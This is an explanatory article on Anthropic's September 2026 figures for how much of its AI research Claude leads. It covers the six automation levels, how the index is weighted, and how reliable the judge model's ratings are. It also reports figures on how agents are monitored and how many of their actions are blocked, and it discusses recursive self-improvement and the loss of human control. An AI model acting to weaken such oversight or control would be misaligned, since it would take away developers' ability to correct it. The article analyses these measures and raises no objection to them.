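# Anthropic's September 2026 measurements of the pace of AI development

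## What Anthropic published on 17 September 2026

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops Claude, a family of AI models. It is one of the "frontier labs", the companies that build the most capable AI. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's AI development is now done by AI, how well the company can oversee the AI agents working on its systems, and where its computing power goes. The figure that made headlines was the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", in the company's terminology, which rose from under 1% in February to 26%.

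Whether 26% is a lot depends on what AI research and development involves and which parts of it a model can already do.

### How a frontier lab makes a model

Training a model like Claude takes two stages. In pretraining, developers feed a neural network a vast amount of text and repeatedly adjust it to predict that text better. In reinforcement learning, they then set the network tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits the second stage with teaching a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

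Both stages take a great deal of labour. Anthropic's earlier essay *When AI builds itself* divides this labour into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and monitor the training runs. Researchers choose experiments, interpret the results and decide which ideas to try next. Engineering and research together make up AI research and development, or AI R&D.

Claude's abilities are very uneven across this work and are strongest in engineering. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

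Claude is also good at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic repeats the same exercise with each new model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

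Choosing the direction of research is harder to test, and Claude is weaker at it. Anthropic's staff collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. They showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026.

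That is real progress, but treating the test as a comparison with human judgement makes the models look better than they are, because staff deliberately picked moments when the human's choice could have been better. Choosing the next step in a debugging session is also a much smaller decision than choosing a team's work for the next quarter. Anthropic says that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals, in both engineering and research.

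### Agents, compute and recursive self-improvement

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own. It might open files, write code, run it, read the error message and try again, without a person typing anything in between. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's staff mostly used chatbots instead, copying short snippets of code from a chat window into a text editor. Coding agents that could edit whole files came next. Today's agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

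Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

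Compute is the processing power of the AI chips that a lab uses to train, run and study its models. Every experiment and every agent uses some of it. In one project from April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for 800 cumulative hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute. Training a frontier model takes far more. Chips that are training the next model can't be used to test a safety idea at the same time, so how a lab divides its compute is evidence about its priorities that its public statements may not provide.

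Recursive self-improvement is the point at which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor without human help. The successor could then do the same. Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet" and that it is not inevitable, but that it could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. The main fear is that people would lose control of the process. Kaplan argues that the world must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because researchers are still so uncertain whether AI systems will have the aims their makers intend.

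AI was already writing most of the code at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. For AI to be building itself, a model would also have to decide what is worth building, which is the part of the job where Claude still lags.

### The authors and the three measurements

The September figures come from the Anthropic Institute, an arm of the company that studies the effects of AI and publishes its findings. According to Park (2026), a detailed summary in Korean titled *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright wrote the piece, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, provided research direction. Anthropic researchers developed the technical proof of concept, and outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposals at a workshop.

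Accounts differ on who leads the Institute. Anthropic named Clark when it introduced the Institute, while Quartz named Favaro in its coverage of a post the two wrote together in June 2026.

The Institute had been moving towards such measurements for months. Its research agenda, which Anthropic (2026) set out in May, included the questions of how to measure the aggregate speed of AI R&D and whether such metrics might give early warning of recursive self-improvement. The September timing also had a more immediate cause. Five days before the figures appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

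The first of the three measurements, the R&D Automation Index, rates each kind of AI R&D work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to AI working with no human in the loop, and gives the share of work at each level. The second covers oversight, including the proportion of agents' actions that pass through Anthropic's monitoring systems, how quickly review follows, and how often the monitors block an action or pass a case to a person. The third is how compute is divided, particularly the share that goes to safety research. Anthropic included compute partly because outsiders may one day need to check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as describing compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

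Park and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, give the headline figures below. An "online" monitor here is a system that checks an agent's action before it takes effect.

| What Anthropic measured | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D work that Claude "leads" | 26% (under 1% in February 2026) | August 2026 |
| AI R&D work in which Claude at least "collaborates" | over 90% | August 2026 |
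| AI R&D work with no human in the loop | 0% | August 2026 |
| Agents' actions that pass through a monitor | 100% | August 2026 |
| Agents' actions that the online monitor blocked | about 0.002%, or 1 in 47,000 | August 2026 |
| Cases that went to a human reviewer | about 50 a week | August 2026 |
| Safety research as a share of AI R&D compute | 6% | 13 to 20 July 2026 |
| Safety research as a share of compute for AI-led AI R&D | 12% | 13 to 20 July 2026 |

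None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work was at the level where Claude "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" in over 90% of the work, so more than 64% was at the "collaborates" level, where it completes large portions of a task under close human direction.

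The oversight figures, by contrast, represent large counts, because they are tiny percentages of enormous totals. IT之家 reports that the 0.002% comes from an analysis of more than a billion agent decisions, which works out to more than 20,000 blocked actions in a single month. About 30,000 agents were active at the same time on the platform Anthropic's staff use most.

The compute figures cover one week in July, while everything else in the table describes August. A single week might fall in the middle of a large training run or between two. Anthropic also cautions that safety research often needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so 6% of the compute does not imply 6% of the effort.

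All of these figures are Anthropic's measurements of itself. The company drew up the categories, held the records and used Claude models to rate how much of the work Claude was doing. Anthropic said in September that it planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor metrics such as these. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) seven weeks later, but the report's main subject was how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

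### How these figures differ from tests of a model

Most public numbers about AI describe what a finished model can do. In SWE-bench, for example, a model receives the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report, and it passes if its fix satisfies the project's own tests. In CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper from the paper's code and data. Models managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. METR measures the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time the task would take a person. That length was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

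Anyone with access to a model can run tests of this kind, which is their great strength, but the results don't show how the model was built. Suppose two labs release models with the same SWE-bench score. In one lab, several hundred engineers wrote the training code by hand. In the other, agents wrote it while a few dozen people supervised. The second lab may be able to produce its next model much sooner, and it has an oversight problem that the first lab barely has. Anthropic makes the same point in general terms, saying that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

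Park also thinks an outsider could use figures on how a lab produces its models to compare inputs, such as compute, with outputs, and get some idea of when the next model will arrive and how capable it will be.

The two kinds of measurement can also diverge in the other direction. Agents might take over more and more of the work without the models improving any faster, if the decisions that people still make limited the pace. A rising automation figure is therefore a reason to look at the capability tests, but it can't replace them.

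Labs have lately begun to publish a number that falls between the two. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the trend in that company's pretraining loss, and Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning, and a lower loss is better. As with the September measurements, only the lab can supply the figure. But it measures the model, and it would be the same whether people or agents had written the training code.

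## The six levels of automation, from no AI to no human

Anthropic borrowed the scale in its R&D Automation Index from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI (吕, 2026, *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*). The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026), published three months before Anthropic's figures, where it was a rough aid to a larger project of listing every task that AI research involves.

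### A catalogue of AI research tasks

O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks and skills each requires. Economists use it to estimate how many American workers have jobs that AI might change, or how much AI might add to economic growth. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, note that much of the research on AI and work relies on its data.

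O\*NET is too coarse for AI research. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 listed tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Almost everything an AI engineer does fits that description, so an economist would learn very little from hearing that AI had automated half of that task.

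Epoch wanted a more detailed list of tasks because forecasters usually extend the trend in something easy to measure, such as compute or the length of software task a model can finish. Neither trend shows how much of a researcher's job AI can do. Fine-tuning a small model is a convenient task to test, but the job also includes less convenient ones, such as coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. With a full list of tasks, a forecaster could see which parts of the work a rising benchmark score covers and which it doesn't.

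Epoch's first version has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, includes watching a training run, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on track. Epoch split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It divided tasks most finely where the work needs "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do such work.

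Epoch then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much it thought the AI models of the time automated it. It called these ratings "quite subjective" and invited others to find better methods, such as sorting records of AI use inside companies by type of task. Anthropic went beyond this suggestion by rating the evidence of its own work against Epoch's levels.

### The levels

Epoch numbers its levels from 0 to 5, and Anthropic calls them AL0 to AL5.

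| Level | Epoch's name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing a write-up | The same work in the same way as before |
| AL2 | Assists | Makes parts of the task meaningfully faster or better | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does "large chunks" under close human direction | Make the decisions and stitch the pieces together |
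| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task end to end from "a high-level ask" | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Completes the task end to end | Little or nothing |

Levels AL0 to AL2 differ mainly in how much AI helps, while levels from AL3 upwards differ mainly in how much people still do. Combining these two questions in one number has a drawback. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) makes a related complaint about a popular scale for programmers, that a single number can show how far someone trusts one agent but not how well that person runs many agents at once.

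### One broken pipeline at six levels

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data, cleans it and passes it on, perhaps to a training run. In Anthropic's example of AL4, as 吕 recounts it, a pipeline fails overnight. An engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, then writes and tests a fix, dealing with any new problems that come up. It then reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. The engineer checks the work and decides whether to deploy the fix.

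Under Epoch's definitions, the engineer at AL0 would spend the same morning reading the logs and repairing the code alone. At AL1, they might ask a chatbot what an unfamiliar error message means instead of searching the web. At AL2, Claude might pick out the suspicious lines in a long log or draft one function of the repair, but the engineer would still diagnose the problem, write most of the code and check all of it.

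At AL3, Claude may write as much code as it does at AL4, but the engineer decides what to do next. For example, when they debug a pipeline, Claude reports that two causes fit the logs, and the engineer picks one. Claude writes the fix, and the engineer decides how to test it. When the test reveals a second fault further down the pipeline, the engineer tells Claude to look there. At AL4, Claude would find and repair the second fault without asking.

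At AL5, an agent notices the failure, repairs it, compares the output with the last good run and deploys the fix. The engineer might read about it the next day or not at all. Epoch's wording allows "little or no human involvement", so a case where a person typed "fix it" and never looked again might also count as AL5. 吕 describes Anthropic's AL5 as completely autonomous, which seems stricter.

For a job like this one, moving from AL4 to AL5 depends largely on permission. Claude already does nearly all the technical work at AL4, so a lab could move the task to AL5 overnight by dropping the approval step, without improving the model. Anthropic's figure of 0% at AL5 therefore reflects both the company's rules and what Claude can do.

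### The comparison with self-driving cars

SAE International, an engineering standards body, also uses six levels, from 0 to 5, to rate automation in cars. A Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 car handles both, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away in certain conditions but must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over as long as it stays within set limits, such as the mapped streets of one city. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

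The resemblance to the levels for self-driving cars is misleading at AL4, the level that made the headlines. A Level 4 taxi can carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but AL4 work by definition has a person who supervises it and approves the result. In that respect AL4 is closer to a Level 2 car. Readers who equate AL4 with a driverless taxi will think Claude works much more independently than Anthropic reported.

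AL4 also differs somewhat from Level 2, where a driver has to catch a mistake as it happens. The engineer can leave Claude alone for an hour and inspect the fix before it goes live.

The two scales also classify different things, since an SAE level describes what a manufacturer designed a system to do, while an automation level describes how people and AI divided a piece of work. The same Claude model could therefore be at AL1 in one team and AL4 in another. A low rating might mean that the model can't do the work, or that nobody has given it the work.

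### Where "collaborates" ends and "leads" begins

Over 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D work is at AL3 or above, so the 26% figure depends heavily on where the raters draw the line between AL3 and AL4. According to 吕, Anthropic acknowledges that this line is subjective. The definitions themselves leave a good deal of room for interpretation.

"Close direction" could mean that a person gives detailed instructions or that the person steps in often. These usually go together, but an engineer could specify the cause of a fault, the files to change and the tests to run, then leave Claude alone for six hours. Another could type "fix it" and spend the afternoon answering Claude's questions. Epoch's definitions don't settle either case. A person "makes calls" at AL3 and "course-corrects" at AL4, and telling Claude that it is working on the wrong bug seems to be both.

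Anthropic's economic research on Claude Code, its coding agent, offers one way to draw the line more precisely. It separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). A classifier attributes each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

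If "close direction" means that a person chooses the approach as well as the goal, the average session in that research looks more like AL3 than AL4, even though Claude makes most of the detailed choices. For work to reach AL4 on this reading, Claude would also have to do much of the planning, as it does in the pipeline example, where the engineer supplies a goal and Claude works out the approach. This seems a better test than counting messages, since a task wouldn't qualify as AL4 just because someone wrote all the directions at the start.

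The line is even harder to draw when agents give work to other agents. 吕 reports that Anthropic's agents delegate tasks to one another and correct each other's mistakes through a shared messaging system. An agent might receive very close direction, but only from another agent. Epoch's definitions cover only human direction, so a rater would have to trace the instructions back to a person and judge what that person asked for.

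The upper boundary of AL4 is also unclear, because supervision can be thorough or minimal. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their Claude agents produced would take half the working week. In response, staff have built tools to keep track of the agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had already become a constraint by June. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes an automated Claude reviewer that checks every proposed code change.

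The engineer who approves the pipeline fix may have read every line, or may have read Claude's summary and seen that another Claude raised no objection. Both could count as supervision at AL4, but the second is close to AL5, and people who are short of time tend towards it.

### What "leads" does not cover

A task's automation level doesn't depend on its difficulty. *Levels of Autonomy*, an essay that applies numbered levels to programming, gives one-off apps as the closest its author gets to level 4. Its example is a demonstration of the physics of vision that Claude built from basically a single prompt. Finding the debugging flag that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs was far harder, but it could receive the same rating.

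A task's importance doesn't affect its level either. Tidying a chart for an internal memo and repairing the pipeline that feeds a frontier training run can both be AL4. One can count for more than the other only when Anthropic weights the ratings and combines them into a percentage.

Epoch's definition of AL4 also does not include choosing the task, which comes from a person. The word "leads" causes the most confusion here, because the person who leads a research project usually decides what it is about. Wheatley described the shift from "collaborates" to "leads" in roughly this sense, as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take AI research. By 吕's account, Anthropic's version agrees with Epoch's, with people setting the high-level goal at the start and making the final decision at the end.

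A list like Epoch's could include setting a research direction as a separate task, alongside choosing the next experiment. Evidence that Claude "leads" on setting a research direction would be significant. An overall figure of 26% isn't evidence of this, because all of it could come from debugging, running experiments and similar work.

Claude's weakness at choosing goals also counts against the stronger reading. HotHardware reports that Anthropic calls the missing ability "research taste", and 吕 describes the same weakness at OpenAI, which announced in early September that it had built an automated AI research intern. The intern was still weakest at deciding what to do, and it needed frequent human intervention on tasks longer than four hours.

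Even AL5 would not mean that Claude was directing research. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, commenting on Anthropic's chart in September, found it somewhat unclear what AL5 would look like but took it to mean full autonomy on a task rather than AI building its own successor. He expects that people will be able to hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task. People will still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise, and which receives no level unless someone writes it down as a task. For example, someone has to notice that the nightly pipeline collects the wrong data, or that the experiment it feeds is no longer worth running.

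The list could also err in the other direction. Epoch points out that AI systems may not need to do everything human researchers do. For instance, they might not need a memo summarising an experiment if they can share the results in other ways. AI could then take over research without some tasks on a list of human work ever reaching AL5, because neither humans nor AI would still be doing them.

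## How the index turns a month of work into a percentage

An automation level describes one kind of work, so to get a figure for the whole company, Anthropic needed a list of the work its staff do and a rule for adding up the ratings. It built the list from records from July 2026.

### Sampling July's work

For each week of July, Anthropic randomly selected 20% of the staff in the departments that build its models. A Claude research agent then used internal documents and Slack messages to reconstruct what each of those people had done that week. This produced a list of about 15,000 tasks.

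The advantage of starting from people rather than their output is that a week of someone's time includes, at least in principle, reading results and arguing about the next experiment. A sample of code changes would have missed everyone who spent the week on those things.

The agent could find only work that left a written record. An engineer who repairs a data pipeline leaves a failure report, a code change and probably a message, while a researcher who gives up on an idea during a walk leaves no record. The list therefore probably includes too much engineering, where Claude is strongest, and too little of the unrecorded thinking that goes into research.

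The sample is large enough that luck matters little for common work. If a kind of work makes up 1% of all tasks, it should turn up about 150 times among 15,000, and chance alone would rarely take that below 125 or above 175. (The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because one person's tasks in a given week tend to resemble each other.)

The sample can miss rare work. A task that comes up once in 15,000 would be missing from more than a third of samples this size. Some of the most consequential work in a lab is rare, such as deciding to start a frontier pretraining run. If nobody made that decision in July, it would not be on the list no matter how many people Anthropic sampled.

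### From 15,000 tasks to 378 ratings

Anthropic arranged the tasks into a tree. IT之家 reports that the tree has 542 nodes, of which 378 are categories at the finest level, so the other 164 must be broader headings. One branch might run from "engineering" through "data" to "debugging data pipelines". The finest-level categories hold about 40 tasks each on average, and the full task list is roughly six times as long as Epoch's. Anthropic then froze the list, which is the task basket it uses to calculate the index.

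Next, a Claude agent gathers evidence on how staff do the work in each category and how much of it AI does. A separate Claude, the judge model, reads that evidence and assigns the category an automation level. The arithmetic needs only one level for each category, whether or not the judge chose correctly.

### The formula and the weights

The share of work at a given level is the sum of the weights of all the categories at that level:

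S(k, t) = Σ wᵢ, summed over every category i for which Lᵢ(t) = k

Here wᵢ is the weight of category i, the fraction of all AI R&D work it represents, and the weights add up to 1. Lᵢ(t) is the level of category i in month t. The headline figure is S(4, August) = 0.26. The share of work in which Claude at least "collaborates" is S(3) + S(4) + S(5), which was more than 0.90 in August.

The weights can matter as much as the ratings. IT之家 reports the number of tasks and categories but not the weights, and 26% would mean quite different things under the most natural weightings.

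With equal weights, each category would count for 1/378 of the total, or about 0.26%. Claude would lead in about 98 categories, compared with at most three in February, when the figure was under 1%. But the result would depend on how finely Anthropic divided each kind of work. Splitting one AL4 category into three would raise the headline percentage even if Claude did no more of the work than before.

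Weighting by the number of tasks avoids this, because the three parts contain the same tasks as the whole. By this measure, Claude led the kinds of work that account for about 3,900 of the 15,000 tasks. But a task can take five minutes or a week. The count also depends on how the research agent divided up each person's time. It might record fixing an overnight pipeline failure as one task, or list reading the logs, writing the fix and testing it as three.

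Weighting by staff time counts a week-long investigation in proportion to the time it takes. But this has an odd effect when measuring automation. As Claude gets better at a job, people spend less time on it, so the job counts for less the next time someone works out the weights.

### A toy index with five categories

This example uses an imaginary small lab with only five kinds of work, loosely based on the engineering and research that Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself*. All the numbers are invented.

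| Category | Level | Share of tasks | Share of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests for new code | AL4 | 10% | 5% |
| Debugging data pipelines | AL3 | 30% | 15% |
| Running experiments | AL3 | 25% | 20% |
| Interpreting results | AL3 | 20% | 25% |
| Choosing the next experiment | AL2 | 15% | 35% |

If the lab weights by tasks, Claude leads 10% of its work, all of it test-writing, and at least collaborates on 85%. If a better model then moves debugging from AL3 to AL4, the headline figure rises from 10% to 40%, because debugging's entire 30% weight moves to the higher level. The share at "collaborates" falls from 75% to 45%, and the share in which Claude at least collaborates stays at 85%.

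The same event looks smaller if the lab weights by staff time, with the headline rising from 5% to 20%. With equal weights, it rises from 20% to 40%. A reader who sees only the headline can't tell which weights a lab used, or that the labs are otherwise identical.

The headline percentage also depends on which boundary a category crosses. If debugging had stayed where it was and choosing the next experiment had moved from AL2 to AL3, the percentage would not have changed, though this would arguably have been the more important change.

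Giving each category a single level can also exaggerate small changes and hide large ones. Suppose Claude led 45% of pipeline repairs one month and 55% the next. If the judge rates the category by its typical repair, the whole category moves to AL4 and the headline percentage rises by 30 points, although Claude took over only a tenth of the repairs, which is 3% of the lab's tasks. Before that, Claude's share of the repairs could have risen from zero to 45% without changing the headline percentage.

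Anthropic's index is much less jumpy than this, because it has 378 categories and the average one accounts for only about a quarter of a percentage point. But a new model usually improves at many related kinds of work at once. If dozens of categories are just below the line between AL3 and AL4, a modest improvement could move many of them up to AL4 in the same month.

### Why freeze the basket?

A consumer price index works similarly. Statisticians choose a basket of goods, weight each good by how much households spend on it, and price the same basket every month. If the basket changed every month, a rise in its cost could mean that prices had gone up, or only that people had started buying more expensive things.

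Anthropic has to avoid the same ambiguity. Suppose the toy lab hires a large team that only writes tests. Claude already leads on writing tests, so the headline figure would rise if the lab redrew its basket, even though Claude had not taken over any new kind of work. If the lab freezes both the categories and their weights, the hiring doesn't change the figure, and any later rise has to come from a change in the ratings.

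This suits the purpose Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives for its own task list, which is to track which parts of research remain unautomated. If Anthropic keeps the July list for a year, anyone with access to the ratings can see which categories are still at AL3 and whether they are the ones that require research taste.

A fixed basket goes out of date. It leaves out work that has appeared since July, keeps the old weight for work that has vanished, and gives too little weight to work that has grown. Consumer price indexes have the same problem. Mobile phones did not enter the US index until 1998, so it missed years of steep falls in their price. Statistical agencies reduce the problem by updating their weights regularly, which the United States and Britain do every year. Even yearly updates would be infrequent at the pace Anthropic reports.

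An index with frozen weights might also fail to register a deliberate slowdown. Anthropic writes that it would expect its numbers to shift if there were coordination on pacing the frontier. But if such an agreement led the company to move half of its engineers from training runs to safety research, the index would not change unless staff also began handing Claude more or less of each kind of work.

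### When AI makes new work cheap

A frozen basket measures how much of July's work, by people and AI, Claude would lead today. This can differ from how much of today's work Claude leads, because having AIs changes what work a company does. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, calls "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure for that reason. That seems too harsh, since the basket still gives a clear measure of something narrower.

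The frozen index can differ widely from the share of current tasks that Claude leads. Suppose that after debugging has moved to AL4, the toy lab does 100 tasks a week and Claude leads 40 of them. Agents then become so cheap that staff ask for 60 extra analyses a week, mostly old experiments with small variations that nobody would have bothered to try before. Claude leads all 60, so it now leads 100 of 160 tasks, or 62.5%, while the frozen index is still 40%.

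When AI makes new kinds of work easy, a fixed basket of tasks tends to understate how much of the current work AI leads. The direction of this error is fairly predictable, because AI's ability to do most of the new work is what made it easy.

Old kinds of work can grow in the same way. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view with which some colleagues disagree, points out that the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job (Kwa, 2026). Suppose coding made up 40% of a lab's tasks, and Claude led all of the coding and nothing else. If the number of coding tasks then rose eightfold while everything else stayed the same, a frozen basket would still show 40%, but a fresh basket weighted by tasks would show 84%, even though Claude could still lead only coding.

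The fresh figure is not always the better one. In a 2025 post about how much of Anthropic's code AI was writing, an author at Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of very low-value code. A fresh basket weighted by tasks would count all of that code as work that AI leads.

The toy lab's 60 extra analyses raise the same difficulty. If the lab learns almost nothing from them, the frozen 40% is closer to the truth than 62.5%. If one of them leads to a much better way of training models, the frozen basket leaves out the most important thing Claude did that week. No method of counting tasks can determine which percentage is more accurate, because that depends on what the tasks are worth.

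### When people keep what AI cannot do

Measuring by staff time biases the result in the opposite direction. Before the better model, the toy lab's staff spent 15% of their time debugging pipelines. Now Claude leads the debugging, and staff only supervise and approve the fixes. This takes a fifth as long, or 3% of their time, and they spend the other 12% choosing experiments.

With the old weights, the headline figure by staff time is 20%, with 5% from tests and 15% from debugging. With fresh weights it is 8%, because debugging now contributes only 3%. The frozen basket therefore overstates the share of people's current work that Claude leads, because it doesn't reflect their move to work Claude can't do.

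The fresh figure has a worse problem because it could fall as the danger of recursive self-improvement grew. Suppose Claude led everything in the lab except choosing experiments, and staff spent 98% of their time on that. A fresh index weighted by staff time would show Claude leading 2% of the work, even though AI did nearly everything. This would mislead anyone watching for early signs of the danger. A frozen basket would show the change, which is a good reason to accept its other faults.

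Some evidence suggests that work at Anthropic is moving in this direction. Wilmers and colleagues found that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation, and that junior technical positions make up a smaller share of its hiring than before. Employees have also turned to what the study calls "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to track them.

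Meta-work shows why it is hard to say whether the index is too high or too low overall. Some of it was presumably already going on in July, so the basket may include it at its July weight, which would be too low if meta-work has grown since. The effect of updating that weight depends on which kind of meta-work grew. Building a monitoring tool is mostly coding, which Claude may well lead, so more of it would push an updated figure above the frozen one. People still decide for themselves whether to trust what thirty agents did overnight, so more of that work would push the updated figure below the frozen one.

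### Rating the months before July

Anthropic's figures begin in February, but it drew the basket from July, five months later. IT之家 reports the February figure but doesn't explain how Anthropic rated the months before July. The obvious method would be to search February's records for evidence of how staff were then doing the work in the July categories.

This would give a consistent series, but the basket would fit the earlier months poorly. It would leave out work that people did in February but had dropped by July, perhaps because Claude had made it unnecessary. It would also include categories that barely existed in February, so the judge would have had little evidence to read about them for that month.

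A Laspeyres index uses the basket from the start of a period, and a Paasche index uses the one from the end. The two can give noticeably different rates of inflation. A comparison between February and August that uses July's basket is closer to a Paasche index.

Suppose debugging made up 20% of the toy lab's tasks in February and grew to 30% by July because Claude made minor faults worth fixing. When debugging moves to AL4, the headline figure rises by 20 points using February's basket and 30 using July's. A basket from the end of the period overstates the rise if the categories Claude handles best have grown, and understates it if the weights come from staff time and those categories have shrunk.

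Anthropic could measure this effect by drawing up a second basket from a later month and calculating that month's index with both baskets. If the old basket gave 40% and the new one 50%, the ten-point gap would come entirely from changes in the mix of work, because both figures would use the same month's ratings. Price statisticians use this kind of overlap to switch baskets without creating a false jump in the series.

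Park lists a common method among the requirements for outside verification of the index. To make labs comparable, that method would have to cover the basket and the weights as well as the six levels. Otherwise, two labs that used the same model in the same way could publish very different percentages because one employed more people to debug pipelines.

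## How far the ratings can be trusted

The index will be wrong if the judge model puts kinds of work at the wrong levels, even if the basket and weights are good. To check the judge's ratings, Anthropic compared them with employees' ratings.

Employees rated work in their own areas without seeing the evidence Claude had gathered. Anthropic reports that the judge and the employee chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. When two employees rated the same work, they chose the same level 35% of the time.

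Keeping the evidence from employees was sensible, because people who see someone else's answer first tend to shift their own towards it. The precision of the results depends on how many ratings Anthropic collected. The 35% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way if it came from 50 pairs of ratings, and about 4 points if it came from 500.

The judge's ratings seem to match employees' ratings better than employees' ratings match each other, and they are almost never far off, but both results are less impressive than they look.

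### How much agreement comes from luck

Two people who rate work at random will sometimes agree, and they will agree more often if most of their ratings fall on one level. For illustration, suppose that the August index had 26% of work at AL4, 65% at AL3 and 9% at AL2, which fits the published figures. If two raters used the levels in these proportions but ignored the work in front of them, they would choose the same level about half the time:

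0.26² + 0.65² + 0.09² ≈ 0.50

Two random ratings would be more than one level apart only when one was AL2 and the other AL4, which would happen about 5% of the time (2 × 0.26 × 0.09). They would therefore be within one level of each other about 95% of the time, compared with 97% for the judge.

But these proportions can't be right for the employees. If they were, two employees would have agreed 50% of the time by chance alone, but they agreed only 35% of the time. Most likely, the employees spread their ratings more widely than the judge did. The test may also have included a different mix of work from the August index.

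The table compares the real results with those expected by chance under two sets of assumptions. In the last column, the judge still follows the August proportions, but employees follow invented ones, with 10% of work at AL1, 25% at AL2, 40% at AL3 and 25% at AL4.

| Comparison | Anthropic's result | Luck, if everyone follows the August proportions | Luck, if employees spread their ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
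| Judge and employee choose the same level | 59% | 50% | 35% |
| Judge and employee are within one level | 97% | 95% | 82% |
| Two employees choose the same level | 35% | 50% | 30% |

Statisticians often summarise such results with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the judge and employees, kappa would be about 0.18 with the August proportions and 0.37 with the invented ones. A kappa of 0.37 is respectable for a subjective rating, but 0.18 is poor. Anthropic's three percentages are not enough to tell which value is closer to the truth. That would take a table showing how often the employee chose each level for each level the judge chose.

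### Why the judge can beat a second employee

The judge may be more accurate than a typical employee, but the scores of 59% and 35% don't show that it is, because a much worse judge could get the same scores.

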